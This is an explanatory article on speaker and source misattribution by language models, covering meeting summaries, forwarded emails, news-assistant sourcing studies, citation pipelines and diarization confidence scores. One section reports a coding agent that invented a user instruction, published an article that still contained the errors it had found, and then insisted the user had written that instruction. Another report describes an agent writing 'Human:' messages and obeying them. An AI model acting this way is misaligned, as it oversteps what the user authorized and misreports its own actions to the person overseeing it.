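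Models also seem to look up a pairing again when they need it, rather than carrying it as they read. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), researchers gave two entities different colors and tried to read the colors from the model's activations. At the first entity's word, its colors were only slightly easier to read than the other entity's, and this advantage disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler. If summarizers work the same way, the model needs access to the original words and their labels while it writes.

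### What happens as the number of pairs grows

*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measures how many entity-task pairs a model can keep apart. The prompts list entities with a one-word task for each, add some unrelated text and then ask for one entity's task. The measure is the number of pairs at which recall falls halfway from the model's single-pair accuracy to chance.

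Across 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, capacity ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the largest number tested. The median was 3 for models trained with methods from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. In the older Pythia family, capacity stayed between 3 and 6 pairs as size increased from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In the newer Qwen2.5 family, it rose from 3 pairs at 0.5 billion parameters to at least 24 at 3 billion, but was 16 at 7 billion.

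Halfway to chance is a very low standard for a summary. The paper describes the decline with a curve:

*r*(*K*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*K* ÷ *K*₅₀)^β)

Here *K* is the number of pairs, *r* is the share of its single-pair performance that the model retains, *K*₅₀ is the number of pairs at which it retains half, and β sets how steeply recall falls. Suppose *K*₅₀ is 16 and β is 1.5, which is within the range the researchers measured. The model retains 50% of its performance at 16 pairs, 74% at 8 and 89% at 4. So a model with a "capacity" of 16 pairs would make a noticeable number of errors with only four.

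A summary usually contains several attributions, so each must be even more reliable for all of them to be right. If each of ten has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

These numbers don't translate directly into error rates for meeting summaries. The tests used arbitrary pairs, so the model couldn't use meaning to infer which items belonged together. In a real meeting it can, because an engineer is more likely than a salesperson to take on a security review. Real meetings are harder in other ways, though. The business meetings in QMSum Mistake had only four speakers but an average of 536 turns, so a summarizer has to attribute many statements to each person. People also change their minds, and Ravulapalli and Chadha did not test whether models keep track of pairs that change.

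The models were also far weaker than today's leading ones. The best open models can do much better. In a similar test in *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026), Qwen2.5-14B picked the right task 97.9% of the time when the prompt contained eight pairs.

Their main finding was that a model can give the wrong answer while its activations still contain the right one. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to identify the correct task. In the 14 models that made enough mistakes to analyze, the probe identified the correct task for about 32% of the wrong answers on average, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight tasks at random. When they pushed the activations toward the probe's answer, accuracy rose in all eight models they tried, by an average of 17 percentage points. Some misattributions may therefore happen because the model fails to use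 information it has already extracted.

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found another case in which models have information but fail to use it. They gave models sentences such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks", and asked what Bob prepares (drinks). The first sentence requires the model to link "food" to two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 all struggled with this, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded. Dora could easily end a meeting with a similar sentence, such as "Ana will write, and Ben will check, the security plan."

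### Why conversation is harder than a list

In a list of pairs, each statement comes neatly attached to its owner. People talking to each other rarely make things so easy.

**Pronouns.** When Chen and Yang sorted 100 chats by what made them difficult, 30 involved people changing roles, for example from asking questions to answering them, which changed who "I" and "you" referred to. "We" is harder to resolve because the speaker's name doesn't show who else is included. If Ben says, "We'll have it done by Friday", he may mean himself and Ana, the whole team or the company.

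*Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) gives a real example from a document that Bensen and a language model had written together. He asked whether "we" were sneaking a different section into the methodology. The model replied, "you've been sneaking theoretical content into a methods section", which made him solely responsible for a joint decision.

**Interruptions.** Ben says, "I'll have the security review", Ana adds, "with the new checklist", and Ben finishes, "done by Friday." The transcript splits Ben's promise in two, with Ana's turn in between. A summarizer may credit Ana with part of the promise or conclude that Ben agreed to use her checklist, which he may not have heard her mention. Eighteen of the 100 chats contained repetition or interruption, and the model's summaries of these chats overlapped less with human summaries than those for any other group.

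**Quotation.** Chen tells the others, "The customer said, 'We'll cancel if this slips again.'" The speaker label correctly identifies Chen, but the customer made the threat. A summarizer that relies on the label alone will report that Chen threatened to cancel.

Dora asks, "Ben, can you finish the review by Friday?" and Ben agrees by saying, "Yes." Ben makes the promise, but only Dora mentions the review and the deadline, so the summarizer has to combine their turns.

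A model can confuse two people who share a name even when it interprets the request correctly. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that chose the right tool for sending an email but sent it to the wrong person named Alex. In the study's overall results, no model chose the wrong tool, but every model family sometimes chose the wrong person, event or document.

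### Debates without speaker names

A summarizer has to rely on such clues even more when the transcript has no speaker labels. Abrougui, Lechien and colleagues (2026) made transcripts like this from French political debates in *Can Small-Scale LLMs Balance Content Accuracy and Speaker Faithfulness*. They removed the speaker's name from each turn, joined the turns together, removed capitals and punctuation, and added typical speech recognition errors.

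In one passage of the original, the moderator Laurence Ferrari asks Nicolas Sarkozy for his solutions, but François Hollande, who is still finishing his own point, says that he will raise an allowance for schoolchildren by 25%. Without the speakers' names, Hollande's promise directly follows the question to Sarkozy, so a sensible reader or a good model would attribute the promise to Sarkozy.

The researchers tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, because their company has to process confidential recordings on its own computers. They looked most closely at two. A DeepSeek model, fine-tuned (trained further) on debates with the names intact, identified all the speakers in 48.3% of the debates. A Mistral model told to work step by step did so in 17.2%. These figures measure only whether the summary named the participants, so a summary that named both candidates but swapped their policies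 would still count.

Fine-tuning also introduced a new error. On five of the company's own debates, the DeepSeek model sometimes attributed quotes to politicians from its training debates. Checking the names against the list of participants would catch this error.

### Mistaking its own words for the user's

The summarizer can be one of the speakers, as when a chatbot recaps its own conversation with a user or a coding agent recalls which instructions it received. Several reports from 2026 describe models that misassigned statements in such cases.

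The programmer Gareth Dwyer described two cases involving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (2026). In January he asked the agent to find the five worst errors in a draft article. It found them, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It took this for an instruction from Dwyer and published the article with the errors. When he questioned it, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" In the other case, it asked whether to continue a search for flights, then answered itself, "That's enough, thanks!"

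In *Claude mixes up who said what*, published in April, Dwyer (2026) blamed the harness, the software that passes messages between the user, the model and its tools. He suspected that it was labelling the model's internal messages as the user's, which would explain why Claude attributed them to the user so confidently. After the article spread, he added in an update that readers had questioned this explanation because people had seen similar behavior in other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website. He also noted that the problem seemed to appear when a conversation approached the maximum length the model could handle.

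*Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the same thing in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. While monitoring training runs on its own, the agent wrote messages that began with "Human:" and then followed the instructions in them. Commenters disagreed about the cause. One suggested that training had taught the model to predict what users write. Another pointed out that chat software marks each turn to show whose it is, and thought these markers had somehow failed.

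The exact text that the software sent to the model could settle the dispute, but a screenshot can't. If that text marked the stray message as the user's, Claude correctly read a wrong label when it told Dwyer that the message was his. If the text marked it as the assistant's, Claude misread a correct label. Both explanations can also be true, since a model may write a message in the user's voice and the software may then label it with the wrong speaker. These are individual reports, so they don't show how often the problem occurs.

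Bensen argues that language models have no dedicated mechanism for tracking sources, so nothing forces them to keep speakers apart. His evidence is limited because it comes from his own sessions and he judged all the cases himself, but Bogdan and Lindsey's experiments offer some support. They examined Qwen3-32B's activations during conversations in which the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. The model recorded earlier characters partly by whether the current speaker had described them, and it had no fixed place for "things the user said". Such a record would depend on the model correctly tracking whose turn it is, though the researchers did not test what happens when that tracking fails.

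In an October study, *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) deliberately produced this kind of confusion. Xu linked two copies of a model so that one could read the other's internal memory, the stored results of processing its text. The setup differs in an important way from ordinary summarizing, where the model reads other people's words as text.

Each copy of the model first read a card that assigned it a priority for choosing a delivery service, such as speed or reliability. Only the partner's card mentioned a surcharge on Thursdays, yet once the copies were linked, the receiving copy could always state the surcharge. But when Xu asked which priority it had received at the start, it gave its partner's priority instead in about 49% of answers, both in Qwen3-4B and in Llama-3.1-8B. Without the link, it never did. Having the partner's name in the partner's memory made little difference.

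Placing the partner's memory before the receiver's own, instead of at the same positions, reduced the error to 5% in Qwen but only to 43% in Llama. It didn't help either model tell whose priority was whose, since both became less likely to name the partner's priority correctly when asked about the partner.

The models' reports of this confusion were also unreliable. In one test, Xu strengthened the link and asked Qwen whether someone else's memory had been inserted into its own. Its answer was yes 96.1% of the time when this was true, but also 93.9% of the time when the inserted memory was a copy of its own. A summarizer's claim that it has kept the speakers apart might be equally uninformative, although nobody has shown this for ordinary text.

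Xu also sent the partner's reasoning as a written message, which is much closer to what a summarizer receives. Neither model mistook the partner's priority for its own when the message carried the partner's name. Without the name, Qwen made this mistake in 14.6% of answers, while Llama never did.

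## How attribution is lost or swapped across documents and quoted sources

A byline or an email's sender line identifies who wrote a document, but the writer is often not the source of the claims in it. A news report may quote an official who cites a study, and a summary could credit a figure to any of the three. Several documents may also repeat or contradict the same claim, and the boundaries between documents can disappear when software joins them into one text or retrieves them in pieces.

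### Sources inside sources

The forwarded email about the outage already has one level of nesting, since the manager's message contains the vendor's. Suppose the vendor also cites someone else: "Your company caused the outage. Our hosting provider's report found that someone on your side had changed a network setting." The manager still adds only "See below." Each level needs its own attribution:

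| Level | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's message | "The manager forwarded an email from the vendor without comment." | "The manager says that the customer caused the outage." |
| The vendor's email, inside the manager's message | "The vendor says that the customer caused the outage." | "The customer caused the outage." |
| The provider's report, inside the vendor's email | "According to the vendor, its hosting provider found that someone at the customer had changed a network setting." | "The hosting provider found that someone at the customer had changed a network setting." |

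The error in the last row is the easiest to miss, because the hosting provider is the source of the finding if the vendor is telling the truth. But nobody at the customer company has seen the report. The email shows only how the vendor described it, and the vendor may have left out a part that blames its own staff.

Removing the inner source instead gives "The vendor says that someone at the customer changed a network setting." This presents the provider's finding as the vendor's own, and a reader would not know there is a report to ask for. If there is room for only one name, the vendor's is safer to keep because the summarizer has the vendor's actual words.

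### How opinions become facts

Hagar and colleagues collected 300 documents on the TikTok ban, in which many people made or reported arguments. The collection had 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They asked ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM the same five questions with 10, 100 and 300 documents. The broadest question was about the main arguments for a ban, and the narrowest asked for the arguments in one court case, with testimony and page numbers. ChatGPT accepted at most 100 documents, so it gave 10 answers, while the other two gave 15 each.

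One of the researchers checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence and found at least one hallucination in 12 of them (30%). Hallucinations here included any claim or description that the documents did not support. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. The samples are small (one more answer with a hallucination would have put ChatGPT at 50%), and the researchers present the figures as a guide to the kinds of error rather than as precise rates.

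Most of the errors were confident descriptions of the documents, such as that an article was "written for a general audience", or attributed claims turned into plain assertions, as with the senator's opinion about TikTok's dangers, rather than invented people or figures. The researchers call the second kind of error attribution drift. All three tools made both kinds, but the study did not count attribution drift separately, so the 30% figure is not its rate.

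Attribution drift is hard to catch by checking facts, because the names, dates and figures may all be correct. It may be more likely with legal documents. A party can identify itself on the first page of a filing and then argue its case in unqualified statements for thirty more pages, and a summarizer that quotes one of those statements has to treat it as an advocate's claim.

### Sourcing errors in answers about the news

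A much larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), looked at sourcing in general. The BBC ran it with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They told the assistants to use each broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

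Reviewers judged whether the sources an assistant provided supported its claims, and they found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. A significant problem could be a claim missing from the cited page, a false or uncheckable statement about where information came from, or an answer with no direct links. This category is much broader than misattribution, since an answer without links can still be right about who said what.

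Gemini also had a large effect on the overall rate of significant sourcing problems, which would have been about 18% without it. It had such problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini gave no direct links in 42% of its answers, and 54% contained false or uncheckable phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources". No other assistant used such phrases in more than 4% of answers. The researchers suspect that these phrases were only a verbal response to the instruction to use a broadcaster's material, so people who don't name an outlet in their question might see fewer of them.

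Two narrower measures are closer to misattribution. The journalists found significant problems with separating opinion from fact in 6% of answers, a category that includes opinions credited to the wrong people. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with the quotations, including altered or invented wording as well as wrong names.

The examples match the errors in the forwarded email:

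- ChatGPT reported that Volodymyr Zelensky had called Ukraine's minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair". The words came from Yulia Svyrydenko, then the economy minister, and the page that ChatGPT cited said so.
- Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis linking climate change to wildfire risk. ZDF had only reported the view of Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. In the same way, "the manager says" replaces the person who made a statement with the person who passed it on.
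- Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. Its source was an interview with a Czech politician, Alexandr Vondra.

When a claim passes through a longer chain of sources, readers may be unable to tell who made it. Asked about a gesture by Elon Musk, Gemini attributed a claim about its meaning to a Wikipedia page. The page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and referred to an article in *Le Monde* that was behind a paywall, so a reader without a subscription could not find out whose view it was.

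The broadcasters do not seem to have repeated the test since. DW, one of the participants, said in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that they were looking for ways to continue it on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still gave the 2025 figures. Today's rates are probably lower, because the share of the BBC's answers with any significant problem fell from 51% in a similar test it ran alone in December 2024 to 37% in 2025.

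### Repeated and conflicting claims

A summary combines sources that search results would list separately. In *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025) give the example of someone who asks what to do in Paris today. Three web pages warn of severe weather and advise people to stay indoors, while two promote a new outdoor amusement park. If the summary recommends the park, readers can't see that the sources disagree or which of them recommended it.

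When documents conflict, the source of a claim affects which claim a model prefers. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models contradictory invented facts attributed to different kinds of source, such as governments and newspapers. The models ranked the sources in a highly consistent order of credibility. However, repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse their preference.

Repetition is poor evidence when documents copy one another. Suppose a vendor emails three people that a customer caused an outage, and each of them forwards the email. If a summarizer finds the three forwarded emails and writes "Three sources say that the customer caused the outage", it misattributes the claim, because the vendor is the only source.

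Jiang and colleagues' method splits a draft summary into separate claims and records whether each source supports, contradicts or takes no position on each one. It then drops sources that show too little informative agreement with the others and rewrites the summary. Their proof that this rewards honest sources assumes that, given whether a claim is true, the sources' positions on it are independent, which is not the case when one document is copied from another.

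The record of positions is still useful because it distinguishes a source that didn't address a claim from one that denied it. In the BBC/EBU study, Perplexity found nothing about Musk's gesture on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not given a Nazi salute.

### Right content, wrong source

Summarizers often receive only parts of a document, because the software cuts it into chunks of a few hundred words and retrieves those that seem relevant to the request. A chunk from the middle of the vendor's email might read, "Someone changed the setting without notice, and service failed twelve minutes later", while the vendor's name is in a different chunk. A summarizer that doesn't receive the chunk with the name may treat the claim as an established fact or credit it to whoever wrote the chunk before it.

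Giving the model all the documents whole avoids this but leaves more wrong documents to choose from. *Summary of a Haystack* (2024) tested ten summarizers and separately scored how many of the expected points each summary contained and how well it cited the documents they came from. When the prompt included every document, capable models still covered the points well, but their citations were often at their worst, about as poor as when the software retrieved documents at random. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro cited about equally well with and without retrieval. Newer models would surely score higher on both measures, but the gap between the two scores shows that a model can extract a claim correctly without keeping track of which document it came from, much as it can lose track of who made a promise.

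Guan separated source errors from content errors more strictly in June 2026, by taking statements from reference summaries of news articles and asking systems only to find the passages that supported them. The content was right by design, so any error concerned the source. On 450 statements supported by at least two documents, an earlier method called "Attribute First, then Generate" found only 38% of the correct sources, and 61% of the sources it gave were correct.

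### What a citation leaves open

A cited page may contain a quotation without supporting the summary's claim about who said it. The page that ChatGPT cited for "balanced and fair" contained those words, so software that only looked for matching text would have missed the error in the sentence about Zelensky. To catch it, a reader has to find the quotation on the page and read the text around it.

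A citation can also have nothing to do with how the summarizer arrived at a claim. Many systems write a sentence first and then search for a passage that supports it. In the BBC/EBU study, the Finnish broadcaster Yle complained of "ceremonial citations", which give an impression of thorough research but don't support the claims. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, but referred to only three of them in the answer. The others included articles on first-class train seats and a 2012 mumps outbreak.

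Hagar and colleagues think citations help explain why NotebookLM made fewer errors than the other tools. They may be right, but the tools also differed in their models and how they handled documents, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of citations. Attribution drift also occurred in NotebookLM.

### Fixing the source before writing

Guan's own system, called CAMS, collects its evidence first and writes the summary from it. It has five steps:

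1. A language model splits each document into short claims that make sense on their own. It also copies the exact words that support each claim. Ordinary software then locates those words in the document, and discards the claim if it can't find a close match.
2. The system groups claims from different documents if they mean the same thing, which requires each claim to follow from the other. It also flags claims that contradict each other.
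3. It selects groups that are important, well supported and not repetitive.
4. A language model writes the summary from the selected claims and ends every sentence with the codes of the groups it used. The codes lead back to the exact words in the documents.
5. A separate model checks that those words support every part of the sentence. The system tries up to two repairs and deletes any sentence that still fails.

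Guan illustrates this with news articles about a drug recall. In one article, the company said an impurity came from an outside solvent supplier. In another, investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration traced the contamination to the company's own plant in Ohio. A language model that summarized the articles directly mentioned "an impurity linked to a third-party solvent supplier", which presented the company's explanation as fact and left out the investigators. CAMS stored both claims, including the words that named their sources, and flagged them as contradictory.

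The comparison below covers three ways of writing a summary with citations. Three annotators judged 255 claims from each system. The figures on conflicts come from 245 other news stories.

| | Direct summary with citations | Attribute First | CAMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims fully supported by the cited text | 68% | 82% | 89% |
| Average time to check a claim | 31 seconds | 14 seconds | 9 seconds |
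| Conflicts between sources that the summary reported | 18% | 22% | 61% |
| Relative computing cost | 1 | 2.5 | 8 |

CAMS takes a lot of computing time because it extracts claims from every document, including those that contribute nothing to the summary. Guan estimates that the time saved in checking exceeds the extra computing time once a reader checks about three claims. CAMS would therefore suit a lawyer preparing a case but not someone skimming a recap.

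In the test with fixed content, CAMS found 64% of the correct sources, and 75% of the sources it gave were correct. Without the second step, which recognizes the same claim in different documents, it found only 31%, fewer than Attribute First. The advantage therefore came mainly from that step.

The timing of citations mattered less for accuracy. Guan ran a version of CAMS that used the same claims but added citations after writing, and an automatic judge found 79% of its citations correct, compared with 84% for the full system. But 11% of this version's sentences were left without an adequate citation. The full system links every sentence to specific words in a document, although those words may not support it.

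### When the source text is unclear

CAMS records the text of each claim, the exact words behind it, their place in the document and the group they belong to. It has no field for the speaker, so the speaker appears only in the text of the claim, as in "the company said the impurity came from a third-party solvent supplier".

This gap is serious for the forwarded email. If the mail program has stripped the sender lines, CAMS can still point to the exact words "Your company caused the outage", but it identifies the manager's message as the source document. A reader who follows the citation will see the same ambiguous text that the system processed.

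The first step can even hide the ambiguity. To make a claim stand on its own, the language model has to replace words such as "we" and "our" with names. If the text doesn't show whose hosting provider wrote the report, the name it fills in is a guess, but the record doesn't mark it as one. When Guan checked a sample of extracted claims, 12% had the wrong person, organization, time or place filled in. Those claims came from news articles, which usually name their sources more clearly than email threads do.

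Later checks may not catch the mistake. The model in the last step compares each sentence only with the cited words. If those words are "the impurity came from a third-party solvent supplier", without "the company said", a summary that states this as fact will pass. The human annotators also saw only the cited words. Their 89% therefore doesn't measure how often CAMS kept the right speaker, and dropping an attribution could have raised the score.

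Hagar and colleagues recommend that tools for journalists keep each statement linked to its speaker at every step. In a system like CAMS, each record could include the full chain of sources, such as "the hosting provider, according to the vendor, in an email that the manager forwarded". Each link would also need to allow "unknown", because a model that must enter a name will enter one even when the text doesn't supply it.

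## Estimating how likely an attribution is to be right

A summarizer can signal doubt about a name only if it receives some measure of that doubt. In a meeting, the first such measure comes from diarization software, which uses voices to choose a speaker for each segment of speech and can record how close each choice was.

### Close calls between voices

Software that clusters voice embeddings can compare each segment with the average embedding of every speaker. If a segment is far closer to its own speaker's average than to anyone else's, the label is probably right. The silhouette score expresses this as one number:

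*s* = (*b* − *a*) ÷ max(*a*, *b*)

Here *a* is the distance from the segment to the average for its assigned speaker, and *b* is the distance to the average for the nearest other speaker. Suppose the software has labelled Ben's promise about the security review as Ana's, with *a* = 0.40 and *b* = 0.44. The score is 0.04 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.09, which is low because the segment is almost as close to another speaker as it is to Ana. A clear segment with *a* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.80 would score 0.75. A negative score means that the segment is closer to a different speaker than to the one on its label.

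In 2024, Chowdhury and colleagues tested this score and several alternatives on the AMI meetings and on their company's recordings of doctors talking to patients. They used four diarization systems: two that clustered voice embeddings, one end-to-end model, and a combination of the other three. The silhouette score was the best measure overall. With each of the three best measures, the least confident 10% of segments contained about 30% of the errors, and the least confident 30% contained about 55%. For the weakest system on the medical recordings, DER was 17.5%. It fell to 12.8% when the researchers set aside the least confident 10% of the speech, and to 7.8% when they set aside the least confident 30%.

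That is useful, but low confidence doesn't mean that a label is probably wrong. Suppose 5% of a meeting's segments have the wrong speaker and the errors follow the same pattern. About 15% of the labels in the least confident tenth would be wrong, compared with about 4% of the rest. Software that flagged that tenth would mostly flag correct labels and would still miss 70% of the errors.

The test also left out overlapping speech, a major source of mistakes. The measures might still work on such speech, since in one medical conversation a method similar to the silhouette score gave low confidence to most of the overlapping segments.

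Chowdhury and colleagues mostly computed the scores with a separate voice model, without using the internals of the diarization system. A company could therefore add confidence scores to speaker labels from somebody else's system if it still had the recording. The company would need a score for each segment, though. An older measure that gives one score to a whole conversation showed no correlation with the error rate on AMI.

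*voxmap-studio* (Yamaguchi, 2026) describes an annotation tool that uses the same comparison of distances to help people correct speaker labels. The tool marks a segment red if the voice is closer to another speaker and amber if the choice was close. In a small trial, one annotator needed 278 edits to label three recordings when starting with automatic labels and these colors, and 761 to label three by hand. The first set of labels was also more accurate. Starting with automatic labels probably saved most of the work, but the trial can't separate that effect from the effect of the colors.

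### From scores to probabilities

Silhouette scores rank segments by how doubtful their labels are, but they aren't probabilities, so a score of 0.09 does not mean a 9% chance that the label is right. A phrase like "probably Ana" needs to be based on a probability. End-to-end models produce probabilities directly, and Plaquet and Bredin (2024) checked how accurate those probabilities were in *On the calibration of powerset speaker diarization models*.

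A powerset model chooses among combinations of speakers, such as nobody, Ana alone, or Ana and Ben together. The one in the study worked on five-second chunks of audio with up to three speakers, at most two of them talking at once, so it had seven combinations to choose from. Its confidence was the probability it gave to the combination it chose. The researchers sorted the predictions into ten groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

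ECE = sum over all groups of (share of predictions in the group × gap between accuracy and average confidence)

If half of the predictions had a confidence of 0.9 and were right 80% of the time, and the other half had a confidence of 0.6 and were right 60% of the time, the expected calibration error (ECE) would be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 5%.

On test recordings from the collections used in training, the ECE was never above 4.3%. Of 11 kinds of recording new to the model, only four had an ECE below that level. Meetings were among the worst, even though the training data included three collections of them. On the new meetings, the model was overconfident at every level of confidence and missed a lot of speech with high confidence. A notetaker could easily have the same problem in an unfamiliar conference room.

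On the new recordings, the stretches with the lowest confidence scores still contained more errors than average, even where calibration was worst. A score can therefore be good enough for choosing which lines to check even if it is too high to show a reader as a percentage.

These probabilities also don't account for errors in matching speakers across a recording. Plaquet and Bredin measured confidence within each five-second chunk, before the clustering step that does this matching. Clustering may put Ana and Ben under one label even if the model's output for every chunk was correct and had high confidence.

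In *Probabilistic Fusion and Calibration of Neural Speaker Diarization Models*, Alvarez-Trejos, Balanya and colleagues (2025) tried to correct the models' probabilities. They knew of only one earlier study of calibration in neural diarization, by Plaquet and Bredin. They ran each model on labelled phone calls between two people and fitted a formula that moved its probabilities closer to how often it was right. They then applied the formula to 148 other two-person calls.

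Calibration can change the labels as well as the confidence, because the software counts someone as speaking when the probability is above 0.5, and calibration moves some probabilities across that threshold. For one model trained only on simulated conversations, calibration reduced the diarization error rate (DER) from 10.4% to 8.4%. After the same model had extra training on real calls, calibration reduced DER only from 8.2% to 7.8%, so much of the larger improvement probably came from exposure to real calls.

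The researchers got these results by correcting the probabilities of the four possible combinations: neither person speaking, one, the other, or both. When they corrected each person's probability separately, DER rose from 10.4% to 12.1%. A four-person meeting has 16 combinations, so fitting the same kind of correction would take more labelled speech.

### What an ordinary transcript leaves out

Most of this information is lost when software writes the transcript, because the software keeps only the label it chose. The pipeline in *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026), for example, assigns each word to the speaker segment that overlaps it longest. Suppose the word "I'll" lasts 0.30 seconds, with 0.16 seconds in a segment labelled Ana and 0.14 in one labelled Ben. The transcript will show Ana, just as it would if the whole word fell within her segment.

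Deepgram's *Speaker Diarization*, a guide for programmers who use the company's transcription service, shows output from a customer call in which the service returns a confidence of 0.97 for the word "hello" and 0.59 for its speaker. The guide then suggests a command that makes the output easier to read. The readable version starts each line with a speaker number but omits the confidence scores, so a language model that summarized it could not tell which labels were doubtful.

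A developer could also mistakenly pass on a confidence score for the words instead of the speaker. Deepgram's *Understanding word confidence scores* defines word confidence as the estimated probability that the service transcribed the word correctly. Google Cloud's *google.cloud.speech v2.types.SpeechRecognitionAlternative* describes a similar confidence field for recognized words and warns that it is "not guaranteed to be accurate". Neither score measures whether the speaker is correct, so every word of Ben's promise could have a word confidence of 0.99 even if the transcript attributes the promise to Ana.

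Several transcription services return confidence scores for speaker labels. The table below is based on the guides from Deepgram and AssemblyAI, pyannoteAI's *Confidence scores*, OpenAI's *Create transcription*, and Smallest.ai's *Speaker diarization*.

| Service or model | Speaker confidence |
|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | For each word and each utterance, but off by default |
| Deepgram | For each word in a recording, but not in live audio |
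| pyannoteAI, precision-2 | For each turn, on request, plus a probability for each speaker every 20 milliseconds |
| pyannoteAI, community-1 (open model) | None |
| Smallest.ai, Pulse | For each word |
| OpenAI, gpt-4o-transcribe-diarize | None in the sample output |

Speaker confidence scores from pyannoteAI and Deepgram may not be comparable. pyannoteAI describes the probabilities it gives for each 20 milliseconds of audio as well calibrated. Deepgram says the same about its word confidence scores, but makes no such claim about speaker confidence in its diarization guide. A developer would have to compare the scores with correctly labelled recordings before treating 0.59 as a 59% chance that the speaker label is right.

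Naming a speaker also requires matching a reliable label to a person. pyannoteAI gives a separate score for how well a stored voiceprint matches a speaker. There might be strong evidence that one person spoke all the lines under "Speaker 2" but only weak evidence that this person is Ben.

Some words are best left without a speaker label. Inworld, which offers speech models from several providers, warns that some words may arrive without a label and advises developers to treat them as unattributed. AssemblyAI's service, by contrast, merges any additional people into the existing labels if a developer sets the maximum number of speakers too low.

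### Keeping the doubt in the text

*SEAL* (Kumar, Paturi and colleagues, January 2025) describes a system that marks speaker confidence in a transcript so that a language model can use it. The system averages the diarization model's probabilities over each word, then tags the word "low" if the average is 0.5 or less, "med" if it is above 0.5 and up to 0.8, and "high" if it is above 0.8. A language model then reads the tagged transcript and corrects the speaker labels.

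In one example, one person asks "how is the knee pain" and the other answers "oh much better now". The diarization model changes speakers one word too early, so the second person appears to say "pain". Both "pain" and "oh" have the tag "low", though "oh" has the correct speaker label.

The researchers tried several ways of presenting the confidence to a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, a small language model. The table shows how much speaker errors added to the word error rate on one set of phone calls:

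| Confidence shown to the model | Added errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Raw probabilities | 6.2 |
| Whole numbers on a ten-step scale | 5.7 |
| "Low", "med" or "high" | 4.8 |

Giving the model raw probabilities produced worse results than giving it no confidence information. Kumar and colleagues had expected this because language models often struggle to interpret numbers. Today's leading models are far more capable and may have no trouble with a value like 0.43, so a developer should test the format with the model that will read it.

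SEAL also prevented the language model from changing the words. With both features, its best versions reduced speaker errors by 24–43%, depending on the calls, compared with the diarization model alone. An older method built specifically for this task did better on two of the five test sets.

SEAL corrects labels but does not write summaries, so these results don't show that a summarizer would hedge when given a "low" tag. The tags also don't name the other possible speakers. If the promise about the security review has Ana's name and a "low" tag, the summarizer can't tell whether the other likely speaker is Ben, who is also an engineer, or Chen, who isn't.

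Someone also has to choose how to combine the scores for eight words into one score for the promise. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) discusses a similar choice when combining scores from short moments of audio into a score for a word. The minimum is sensitive to a single doubtful moment, while the mean is more balanced. For a promise made by one person, the mean is probably better, because a low score on the first word often means only that the speaker boundary is slightly off. Multiplying the scores would be a mistake because it treats each word as if a different person might have spoken it, so eight words with a confidence of 0.9 each would give 0.43.

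### Asking the summarizer for a probability

Speaker confidence doesn't cover the summarizer's own mistakes, such as attributing a promise to Ana when the source correctly labels it as Ben's. These mistakes cause nearly all misattributions in email threads with intact sender lines.

The method that needs the least computation is to ask the model how likely an attribution is to be right. After the model writes "Ana will finish the security review", the software can ask it how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that Ana made that promise. This adds only a few words of output per claim, but the model may give a plausible number with little evidence behind it.

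Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs*, found a clear case of this with audio. They gave six models pairs of clips from celebrity interviews and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100 that both clips had the same speaker. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts different-speaker pairs at the same rate as it wrongly rejects same-speaker pairs. Guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%.

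The six models' equal error rates ranged from 23% to 45% on the main test, compared with 0.9% for software built to recognize voices. No model used more than 16 of the 101 possible scores, and one gave no usable answer for 76% of the pairs.

The best of the six, an audio version of GPT-4o, had an equal error rate of 23%, which rose to 39% on a harder test where both speakers always had the same gender. It had probably relied heavily on gender to tell people apart. When the researchers instead fed voice embeddings into a small language model and trained it to compare speakers, the rate was 1.9%. So it makes more sense to give a summarizer the diarization software's confidence than to ask it to judge the voices itself.

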